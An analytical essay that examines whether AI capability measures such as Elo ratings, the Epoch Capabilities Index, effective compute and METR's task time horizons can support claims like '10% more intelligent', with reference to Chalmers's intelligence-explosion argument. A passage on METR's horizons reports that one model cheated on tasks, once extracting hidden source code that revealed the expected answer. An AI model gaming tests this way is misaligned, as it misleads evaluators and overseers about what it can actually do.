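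In their own experiments, Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and Pentago, another game about getting pieces in a row. They rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players, and found an α of 0.55 for both games. When the networks had ample training, strength also grew as the number of network parameters to the power of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago.

| Game | Elo points per tenfold computing power | α | Gain in strength from 10% more computing power | Expected score with twice the computing power |
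|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 500 | about 1.3 | 13% | 71% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 5.4% | 59% |

Hex therefore has increasing returns to computing power when measured by strength, while the other two games have diminishing returns. When measured in Elo, all three have diminishing returns, because each further gain of 100 points requires multiplying the computing power again. Thorstad's argument from hardware growth relies on patterns like the one in Elo.

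In Connect Four, 10% more computing power adds 5.4% to a player's strength, which resembles Chalmers's example in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation. But Chalmers's increases keep halving with each generation, while the Connect Four gain stays at 5.4% for each further 10% of computing power until the player approaches perfect play. The experiments also measure only how much computing power improves a player, not how much a better player could improve its successor.

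Neumann and Gros could not explain why Hex has a larger exponent. The cause may be the game itself or the networks, since Jones varied both their depth and their width while Neumann and Gros kept the depth constant. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) later reported power laws for network size in Oware and checkers too, though not every game follows one over the whole range. Fogelson and colleagues note that the ratings of historical chess and Go programs also rose with the logarithm of computing power. The pattern is therefore fairly general, but the exponent depends on the game and the training method.

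### Whether strength is a natural ratio scale

Strength has a meaningful zero, at which a player loses every game against anyone of positive strength. It also needs no agreed unit, since the predictions depend only on the ratios between players' strengths. But those ratios depend on what counts as a contest.

Suppose the federation stops rating single games and rates matches instead, and the first player to lead by two games wins the match. Leaving draws aside, a player with odds of 2 to 1 in each game has odds of 4 to 1 in the match. The new rule squares all the odds. A player who was rated 10% stronger than an opponent is now rated 21% stronger, and every gap in Elo doubles, although nobody's play has changed. The Bradley-Terry model fits the matches as well as it fitted the games.

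The single game is not clearly the natural unit, because its length is also a matter of convention. Hex players can choose a larger board, and a longer game may give the better player more opportunities to use their advantage. Comparisons between Elo gaps are less affected by the change of rule. If one player leads another by 100 points and a third by 200, the second lead is twice the first for both games and matches, because the new rule multiplies all gaps by the same number. An interval scale allows this change.

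The Elo gap between two players also depends on how draws are counted. Suppose two strong chess players draw 90 of every 100 games, and the better one wins nine and loses one. The better player scores 54%, a lead of 28 Elo points. If they replayed every draw until somebody won, the odds would be 9 to 1 in the better player's favor, and the lead would be 382 points. Counting a draw as half a win is a sensible rule for tournaments, but nothing about the players makes it the correct rule for measuring ability.

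Games with a known solution also have a limit to how well anyone can play. The steady rise that Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four ended when their players came within about ten points of a program that plays perfectly. For Hex, Jones fixed the arbitrary constant by setting perfect play at zero. The zero on his scale therefore reflects a fact about the game, but it is at the top, so weaker players have negative ratings. A player who improves from −400 to −200 has halved the distance to perfect play in Elo points. This comparison is meaningful, but only for Hex on a board of a certain size. Jones found that the distance from random to perfect play grows with the board, and that each increase in board size, for instance from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, multiplies the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven.

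AlphaZero is also a small example of a system that improves partly through its own work, because each version of the network learns from games that earlier versions played. In Jones's experiments with Hex, every training run eventually plateaued. This is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, since play on a small Hex board can't improve beyond perfect and people designed the learning algorithm. But it shows that a self-improving process can grow exponentially stronger for a long stretch and still stop at a level that the task determines.

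The Bradley-Terry model also makes a prediction that can fail. If A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 2 to 1 against C, then A should have odds of 4 to 1 against C. This means that gaps in Elo must add up, which is similar to Michell's requirement that the degrees of a quantity add up like lengths. The gaps do not add up in rock-paper-scissors. If three programs each beat the next one 75% of the time in a circle, the model gives them all the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing. Jones points out that the ratings then carry no information.

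A successful prediction shows that one number per player is enough to account for the results. The square or the logarithm of strength would account for them equally well, so the prediction's success doesn't show which form of the number measures the amount of ability. Lord's objection to the Rasch model applies here too.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI models do not play games against one another, so researchers usually compare them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems scored from 0 to 100%. Each benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty, so it cannot distinguish between models so weak that they all score close to zero, or so strong that they all score close to 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models over a wider range.

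Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. If s is the share of problems that the model solves, then

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α × (C − D)

This is the Rasch model with an extra factor α for each benchmark, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. An AI model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D solves half the problems. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had been tested on only some of the benchmarks, but the overlaps make it possible to compare them, much as chess ratings can compare two players who have never met.

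The data don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit. Adding the same number to every C and D changes no prediction. Multiplying every C and D by a constant, while dividing every α by it, also changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero point and the unit by giving a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. For the published index, Epoch instead set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

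| Model | Score in Ho and colleagues | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.65 | 150 |
| Rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 66% | 19% |

The percentages in the last row disagree because the two scales have different zeros, but ratios of differences nearly agree. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 20% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the first scale and 17% on the second. This small discrepancy arises because the scores come from slightly different sets of data. Epoch states that absolute ECI values are "meaningless by themselves".

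Among models released up to December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI at 154, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 153 and GPT-5.2 at 152. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, with Gemini 3 Pro's running from about 152 to 158. The best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024.

What "10% more capable than GPT-5" means therefore depends on the scale. On the ECI, it would be a gain of 15 points, or about a year of progress at that rate. On the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, it would be a gain of 0.265, equivalent to about 6 ECI points, or five months.

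### Why a speed-up of 90% can have a meaning

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This percentage compares two rates, each a difference in scores divided by a length of time. Moving the zero of the scale changes neither rate, and changing the size of the unit multiplies both by the same factor, so the percentage stays the same.

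Ho and colleagues found nearly the same acceleration on their own scale, where the yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689, or from about 8 to about 16 ECI points. The second rate is 1.95 times the first on both scales.

An acceleration in 2024 seems likely, but the 90% figure is rough. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They counted only accelerations of at least twofold, and the one in the real data falls just short of that. Including the sparser data from before 2023 reduces the estimate to about 1.7 times. Epoch also notes that a separate measure, based on how long tasks take people, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

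The comparison of rates also assumes that the ECI is an interval scale. According to Epoch, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the formula used to connect capability to benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues tried another formula, in which the score rises in a straight line with capability between limits of 0 and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well.

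Gains that are equal under one formula can be unequal under the other. Suppose one model raises the best score on a benchmark from 50 to 60%, and a later model raises it from 80 to 90%. Both gains in capability are the same size under the straight-line formula, but the second is exactly twice as large under the original formula, because the odds of solving a problem rise by a factor of 1.5 in the first case and 2.25, or 1.5 squared, in the second. Other benchmarks limit how far the overall scores can differ, but there is little more reason to think one formula is the true one than the other.

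If only the order of the scores were meaningful, the acceleration could disappear. Whenever the best score rises continuously over time, the scores can be rescaled, without changing their order, so that it rises in a straight line. The claim that progress sped up by 90% therefore assumes that equal steps on the ECI are equal gains. This is a substantial assumption, but a weaker one than calling a model "10% more capable" requires, because that also needs a scale with a meaningful zero.

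### Differences between benchmarks

With Elo, we can take a single game as the unit and convert ratings back into strengths. The ECI has no equivalent of strength that works for all benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own factor α. A gain in capability that doubles the odds of success on one benchmark quadruples them on another whose α is twice as high. Raising α has the same effect as lengthening a match, and there is no reason to treat one benchmark's α as the standard for intelligence in general.

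A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. If one model is better at programming and another is better with images, their order on the index depends on how much weight each skill receives. The weights are partly accidental, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence. The formula still predicts most scores fairly well, which makes a general capability score a useful summary.

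The difference reading of Chalmers's thesis makes sense on an index of this kind if equal steps on the index represent equal gains. But the index only estimates how far one model is ahead of another on their own test results. Comparing how well they design other models would require scores for the best models each could build, which their own results on existing benchmarks do not provide.

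## Computing power and its logarithm

Unlike a capability index, computing power does not depend on a choice of tests, because engineers can count the arithmetic operations that go into a model without testing it. The count has a true zero, so "10% more" is meaningful. But it measures how much computation developers put into a system, while the proportionality thesis is about how intelligent the system is.

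### A ratio scale, but of an input

Engineers usually measure computation in floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training a model takes a very large number of them, and running it afterwards, called inference, takes additional operations. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations is twice the size of one of 10²⁵, whether engineers count single operations or billions of them.

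According to *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, OpenAI used about 70 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again for GPT-4. Each model was noticeably better than the last, but few people would call it 70 times as intelligent.

Computing power has a true zero, but this does not fix the ratios between intelligences. Even if a system that does no computing has no intelligence, intelligence could rise in proportion to computing power, to its square root or to its square, since all three are zero when computing power is zero. A hundredfold increase in computing power would multiply intelligence by 100 in the first case, by 10 with the square root and by 10,000 with the square.

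One could use computing power as the scale of intelligence. The proportionality thesis would then be mostly about budgets, because a system's design ability would be the largest training run it could bring about, which depends on money, chips and electricity. But a better designer might get a better model out of the same number of operations, and a raw count of operations would not measure that improvement.

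### Effective compute

Effective compute gives this credit by multiplying the number of operations C by an efficiency factor A:

E = A × C

An older reference algorithm would need A times as many operations as a new algorithm to reach the same performance. If the new algorithm needs 10²⁵ operations and the reference algorithm needs 3 × 10²⁵, A is 3.

Better algorithms can make up for a lot of hardware. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994. For AI models, Forethought uses Epoch AI's estimates that the computing power used in training runs grows fourfold each year, while better algorithms cut the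 amount needed for the same performance to a third. Effective compute therefore grows about twelvefold a year.

On this scale, the proportionality thesis does reward good design. A designer that makes training 10% more efficient raises the effective compute of the next model by 10% with the same chips. (More efficient algorithms also let those chips run more AI researchers, which is why some models of AI progress treat efficiency as a stand-in for research labour.)

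But effective compute is a ratio scale only if A is the same for training runs of every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers a new algorithm that is worth twice the computing power in runs of about 10¹⁵ operations and 1,000 times in runs of about 10²⁵. If a developer uses it to train one model of each size, the larger model has 10¹⁰ times the effective compute of the smaller one when the new algorithm is the reference, and 5 × 10¹² times as much when the old one is. Switching references therefore changes the ratios, which switching from inches to feet does not. If the new algorithm's advantage grows as a power law between the two sizes, a 10% gain in effective compute by the new reference is a 12.9% gain by the old one.

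Multiplying yearly factors may also overstate long-run progress. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov argues that most algorithmic improvements help only with the methods in use at the time and stop mattering a few years later. A commenter doubts that this matters much in practice, since many improvements keep their advantage in larger runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, kept its advantage over the older LSTM networks.

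A gain in effective compute need not be a gain in intelligence. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median estimate of a millionfold increase in the first year of rapid AI-driven research. It notes that developers could use better algorithms to run more copies of a system, run it faster or make it more intelligent. Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, so only making the system more intelligent would count as a step towards AI++.

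### Intelligence as the logarithm of resources

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he chiefly meant training compute, data and inference compute. If he is right, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and exponential growth in spending produces linear growth in intelligence.

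Altman did not say how he measures intelligence, so his statement is partly a proposal about which scale to use. He also claimed that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds one point of intelligence. If every point made a system ten times as valuable, value would grow in proportion to resources. If successive points multiplied its value by 10, 20 and 40, value would grow faster than resources. The same spending would then yield diminishing returns in intelligence but increasing returns in value. Altman, whose company depends on exponentially increasing investment, concluded that he saw no reason for it to stop.

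OpenAI's results for o1, a reasoning model from September 2024, fit his description. On a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute and with that of inference compute. Such lines must eventually flatten, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Language models' performance at predicting text follows a slightly different curve. Researchers measure prediction error as a "loss", where lower is better. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the computing power. Forethought defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss and finds that it is proportional to computing power raised to the exponent 0.05. On this measure, 10% more computing power gives about 0.5% more accuracy, and 10% more accuracy requires 6.7 times the computing power.

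This is a power law, but its exponent is so small that the curve is hard to tell from a logarithm. After a thousandfold increase in computing power, which is halfway to a millionfold increase on a logarithmic scale, the power law predicts 1.41 times the original accuracy. A straight line against the logarithm between the same endpoints gives 1.5 times. Forethought adds that a year of algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for every level of accuracy to a third but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged.

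The percentages also depend on what counts as zero loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. If the lowest possible loss were 2, the improvement from 6 to 3 would reduce the avoidable loss from 4 to 1. Accuracy defined by avoidable loss would then quadruple instead of doubling, and the exponent between these two points would be 0.1 instead of 0.05. *General capability*, an essay on the measurement of AI progress, likens prediction accuracy to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly.

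Progress since 2024 fits a fixed logarithm only loosely. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the ECI's rise of about 15 points a year is roughly 14 points per tenfold increase. At that fixed rate, steady growth in effective compute would raise the index steadily, but the best score began to rise much faster in 2024. Either effective compute also began to grow faster, or each tenfold increase began to add more points.

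One possible reason is that developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which makes inference compute more important because performance then depends on how long a model runs. For example, a model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, which is useful if someone can check the answers. Combining training and inference compute into one figure for "resources" requires an exchange rate between the two, and Altman gives none.

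### What "10% more" means on a logarithmic scale

If a developer trains three models with 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, the base-10 logarithms of those counts are 25, 26 and 27. These values would be different if the developer counted in larger units instead of single operations.

| Training operations | Logarithm, counting single operations | Gain in per cent | Logarithm, counting units of 10¹⁵ | Gain in per cent | Logarithm, counting units of 10²⁴ | Gain in per cent |
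|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 25 | – | 10 | – | 1 | – |
| 10²⁶ | 26 | 4.0 | 11 | 10.0 | 2 | 100 |
| 10²⁷ | 27 | 3.8 | 12 | 9.1 | 3 | 50 |

Measuring computing power in a larger unit subtracts the same number from every logarithm. The logarithm of computing power is therefore an interval scale, although computing power is a ratio scale. The percentages depend entirely on the unit, but each model is one point ahead of the previous one in all three versions, and one point always means ten times the computing power.

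The choice of unit greatly changes what Altman's statement implies. If intelligence is the logarithm of the number of training operations, a model twice as intelligent as the first one in the table would need 10⁵⁰ operations. Counting in units of 10¹⁵ operations lowers that to 10³⁵ operations, and counting in units of 10²⁴ lowers it to 10²⁶.

Chalmers's example of a 10% gain that yields only a 5% gain in the next generation therefore has no meaning on the scale of log effective compute, but his reading in terms of differences does. If each system can design a successor one point higher on this scale, each generation has ten times the effective compute of the one before.

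### Benchmark curves and IQ

Some supporters of the logarithm cite the shape of benchmark results. As models improve, their scores on a benchmark follow an S-shaped curve from near 0% to near 100%. The curve is roughly symmetrical when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, and scores on most benchmarks rise from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows by a factor of between 3 and 100.

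Suppose models score 10% on a benchmark at 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, 50% at 10²⁵ and 90% at 3.2 × 10²⁵, a tenfold increase overall. On a linear scale, the rise from 50% to 90% takes about three times as many extra operations as the rise from 10% to 50%, and the curves for harder benchmarks are wider. On a logarithmic scale, the curves are symmetrical and similar in width, which supporters regard as a sign that this is the natural scale.

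They also compare these curves with those for IQ test questions. On average, a person's chance of answering a question correctly rises from 10 to 90% over about 50 IQ points. Equating the two widths gives about 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, with a rough range of 25 to 100. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then require 18 tenfold increases, or from 9 to 36 given that range. On this view, physical limits on computing rule out an IQ in the thousands.

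Direct tests suggest a smaller gain in IQ points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which gives AI models IQ questions that it keeps offline, recorded a rise in scores from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the first half of 2026. That is 15 to 20 points a year, and roughly the same for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Supporters consider this an underestimate, because some questions are much easier for the models than for people and others are much harder.

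Critics reply that the curves get this shape from how benchmarks are made. Nobody publishes a benchmark that current models already solve, and gains on a fixed test must shrink as scores approach 100%. The curves would therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. This is a good objection to treating the flattening as a fact about intelligence. It doesn't explain why the curves have similar widths, but test designers partly control width too, since a wider mix of easy and hard questions gives a wider curve.

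A symmetrical curve does not favour the logarithm, for the reason Lord gave about the Rasch model. If the logarithm of the odds of solving a problem rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, then the odds themselves rise as a power of effective compute, so the two descriptions predict exactly the same scores.

Other critics point out that loss follows a power law, and that a model's test scores rise linearly with how well it compresses text, which is closely related to loss. Supporters answer that this relationship is linear only over a short range and that scores follow an S-shaped curve over a longer one. Another objection concerns small models trained on the output of larger ones. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 50 IQ points, some of these models should be 30 to 100 points less intelligent than their larger counterparts, but to some users the gap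 does not seem that large.

The comparison with IQ is the weakest part of the case. Most test publishers calculate IQ from ranks, so the width of a curve in IQ points depends on the bell shape they impose. At least one supporter has since conceded that the analogy was unjustified. Even if the scores formed a bell curve naturally, that would not show whether they measure intelligence or its logarithm. Intelligence tends towards a bell curve if many independent factors add up to produce it, but its logarithm does if the factors multiply, so that one failing part can disable the whole brain. Also, the brains of two people 50 IQ points apart do not differ tenfold in computing power, so most of the supposed difference in effective compute would have to come from efficiency.

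### Thorstad's argument from hardware

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows less than in proportion to hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. He adds that anyone who accepts this increase must explain what "intelligence" means here and why it should bring a proportionate ability to design intelligent systems.

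Taking the logarithm makes the numbers smaller but no better defined, because their ratio depends on the unit. The logarithm rose to 3.1 times its 1972 value if the unit is a single transistor, and to 14.8 times if the unit is a thousand transistors. Only the difference between the 1972 logarithm and the later one, about 7.5 tenfold increases, is the same in both units.

Thorstad also claims that if intelligence grows less than proportionally to computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. This is true if the relationship is logarithmic, but not if it is a power law. If intelligence were computing power raised to the power of 0.05, and computing power doubled every year, intelligence would still grow exponentially, by 3.5% a year.

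Weak returns to hardware would not refute the proportionality thesis, which relates a designer's intelligence to that of its best design. A more intelligent designer may improve the algorithms as well as use more chips. Thorstad's argument mainly counts against the hope that more hardware alone will be enough.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thorstad's main evidence comes from Thompson and colleagues, who compared performance with computing power over long periods in five fields. They concluded that linear improvement takes exponential growth in computing power.

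| Field | Measure of performance | Change with ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in temperature forecasts three days ahead | −0.33 degrees Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% |
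| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 85% |

The protein result relies on only five systems, because few teams reported their computing power. The oil result covers one company and is adjusted for wells becoming harder to find each year. The adjusted success rate can exceed 100%, so it is no longer a real success rate.

In chess and Go, measured progress depends on the scale used. Ten times the computing power makes a program about four times as strong, so strength rises roughly as computing power to the power of 0.6. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year and Go programs gained 84, so their strength grew exponentially, by 24% and 62% a year respectively.

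One forecast about chess doesn't depend on the choice between Elo and strength. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), cites an estimate that perfect play would rate around 3600, about 100 points above the best program of the time. It concludes that progress was likely to level off soon.

For weather forecasts, the result depends on which other measure one chooses. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. If accuracy is the reciprocal of the error, a further fall from 3 degrees to 2 raises accuracy by 50%, and a fall from 2 to 1 raises it by 100%, so a steady fall in error becomes an accelerating rise in accuracy. But the finding still holds if we measure how far ahead forecasters can predict with a given accuracy. On Thompson and colleagues' fitted lines, making a five-day forecast as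 accurate as a three-day one takes roughly 700 times the computing power, and further days multiply the computing power needed again.

The protein score has a maximum of 100, so it cannot grow exponentially for long, however the underlying ability changes. If we treat the score as a share of a perfect match and convert it to odds, a gain of 6.7 points multiplies the odds by 1.3 when it starts from 50 and by 3.3 when it starts from 90.

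Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same data and found exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. These curves fit about as well. In Go, computing power explains 63% of the variation instead of 49%, but the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the first concerns the logarithm of the rating and the second concerns the rating itself. The exponents for chess and Go have little meaning because they describe percentage changes in Elo.

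Thorstad anticipates the objection that such measures are only imperfectly related to intelligence. He replies that proponents are welcome to offer others that show consistent exponential growth, but have so far offered no plausible ones. The strength of chess programs meets this request as he words it, but so would the exponential of any steadily rising score. To give a useful answer, proponents would need an independent reason to count equal ratios on the new measure as equal gains. Thorstad would need to defend his linear measures in a similar way, because nothing in chess makes 100 Elo points a more natural step than a fixed percentage increase in strength.

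The length of task that AI models can complete has become the best-known measure that grows exponentially. Task length is given in hours and minutes, so it has a true zero, but *General capability* suggests that it is roughly the exponential of a total test score.

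## Task horizon: ability measured in human working time

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in 2025 to compare models whose abilities differ too much for any single benchmark to cover. A model's horizon depends on how long people would need for the tasks, which tasks the model attempts, and what success rate is required. "A 10% longer horizon" may therefore be less well defined than "10% taller", even though time, like height, has a true zero.

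### How METR estimates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. METR first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster, takes a programmer eight hours.

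METR then timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, recording over 800 attempts that lasted 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β (beta) is the slope of the curve, then the probability p of success satisfies

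ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

When the task is as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The equation has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that human working time fixes the difficulty of each task in advance. The equation implies that the odds of success are (h/t)^β. For example, a model with a 60-minute horizon and a β of 0.86 has odds of 4 to 1 on a 12-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 12 minutes.

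The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Horizons and doubling times since 2023

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and measured some of the models again.

| Model | Release | Horizon on the original suite (minutes) | Horizon on the larger suite (minutes) | 95% interval on the larger suite |
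|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The longest horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 (interval 107 to 161 days), and every 89 days from 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 11 hours 59 minutes.

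By then the suite had too few long tasks. Only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on just five of them, and none took more than 30 hours. In its progress report for February 2026, METR called the suite "now nearly saturated", and since May it has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A handful of tasks can also change a result considerably. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks.

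In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The new suite includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is a reason to be cautious about using the horizon to measure design ability, since long coding tasks may not require the same judgement.

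In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that models have far shorter horizons on real research tasks inside OpenAI than METR's chart suggests. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. His figures and METR's can both be correct, because they cover different tasks. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require vision than for software tasks.

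### Whether twice the horizon is a fixed amount of ability

Converting horizons from minutes to hours leaves the ratio between two models unchanged, as a ratio scale requires. But the ratio can change with the success rate used to define the horizon. On the original suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of earlier models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes, this would mean an 80% horizon of 9 to 14 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon is about five times as long as Sonnet's at 50% success, but would be only two to three times as long at 80%.

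Even the order of two models can change with the chosen success rate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 173 minutes on the original suite, much shorter than Opus 4.5's. If its 80% horizon was also four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, it was between 29 and 43 minutes, slightly longer than Opus 4.5's.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. The ratio between two models' horizons changes with the success rate only if their curves have different slopes. In its March 2026 analysis, METR found that giving all models the same slope predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than giving each model its own slope. METR also cautions that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. One curve is fitted to all of a model's results, so doing better on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

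Even with a common slope, the horizon would not be a ratio scale of ability, because Lord's objection to the Rasch model applies here too. Taking the square root of every horizon and task length, and doubling β, leaves every prediction unchanged, but a model with four times another's horizon then scores only twice as high. The only reason to prefer hours to their square roots is that the time people took to do the tasks was measured in hours.

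The clock gives different ratios for different people. If contractors took ten times as long as experienced staff on every task, switching from one group to the other would be like switching units. But when METR compared contractors with the people who maintain its own software, the contractors were between about 5 and 18 times slower. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, while another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113. The second problem is four times as long as the first for maintainers but only 1.4 times as long for contractors. (The contractor's solution to the second problem also still needed small changes.)

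The ratio between two models' horizons also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon is 16 times that of the later version of GPT-4 on METR's original suite and 59 times on the larger one. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon about six times as long as Claude 3 Opus's on METR's original tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was 62, partly because the task lengths there were annotators' estimates, which were much too short for the easiest problems.

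Results also depend on what counts as completing a task. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval | Compared with Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 0.9 times |
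| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 6 times |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – | over 22 times |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable because a user would not want a solution that passes the test without doing the task. But this makes the measured horizon depend on a model's tendency to cheat as well as on its ability.

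The scale also lacks a clear human level. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people who attempted the tasks, they got a horizon of about an hour and a half, not the roughly eight hours one might expect of people given eight hours for a task. They consider this figure artificially low, because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early. If an hour and a half is human level, the best models passed it in 2025, but nobody would conclude that they had become AI+.

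In the fitted model, a 10% longer horizon raises the odds of success on every task by the same proportion. If β is 0.86, the odds rise by about 8.5%, so a 50% chance becomes 52%. If β is 0.58, as Opus 4.5's two horizons imply, the odds rise by only 5.7%. METR advises against reading anything into a 10% difference in horizon. The uncertainty in a single horizon estimate has typically been a factor of two in each direction, and more for the best models.

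### A constant rate of failure

In 2025 Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why models succeed less often on longer tasks. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time that a task represents. Longer tasks are then harder only because they give the model more opportunities to fail. Its probability of success on a task of length t is

p = 2^(−t/h)

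where h is again the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. A model with a horizon of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

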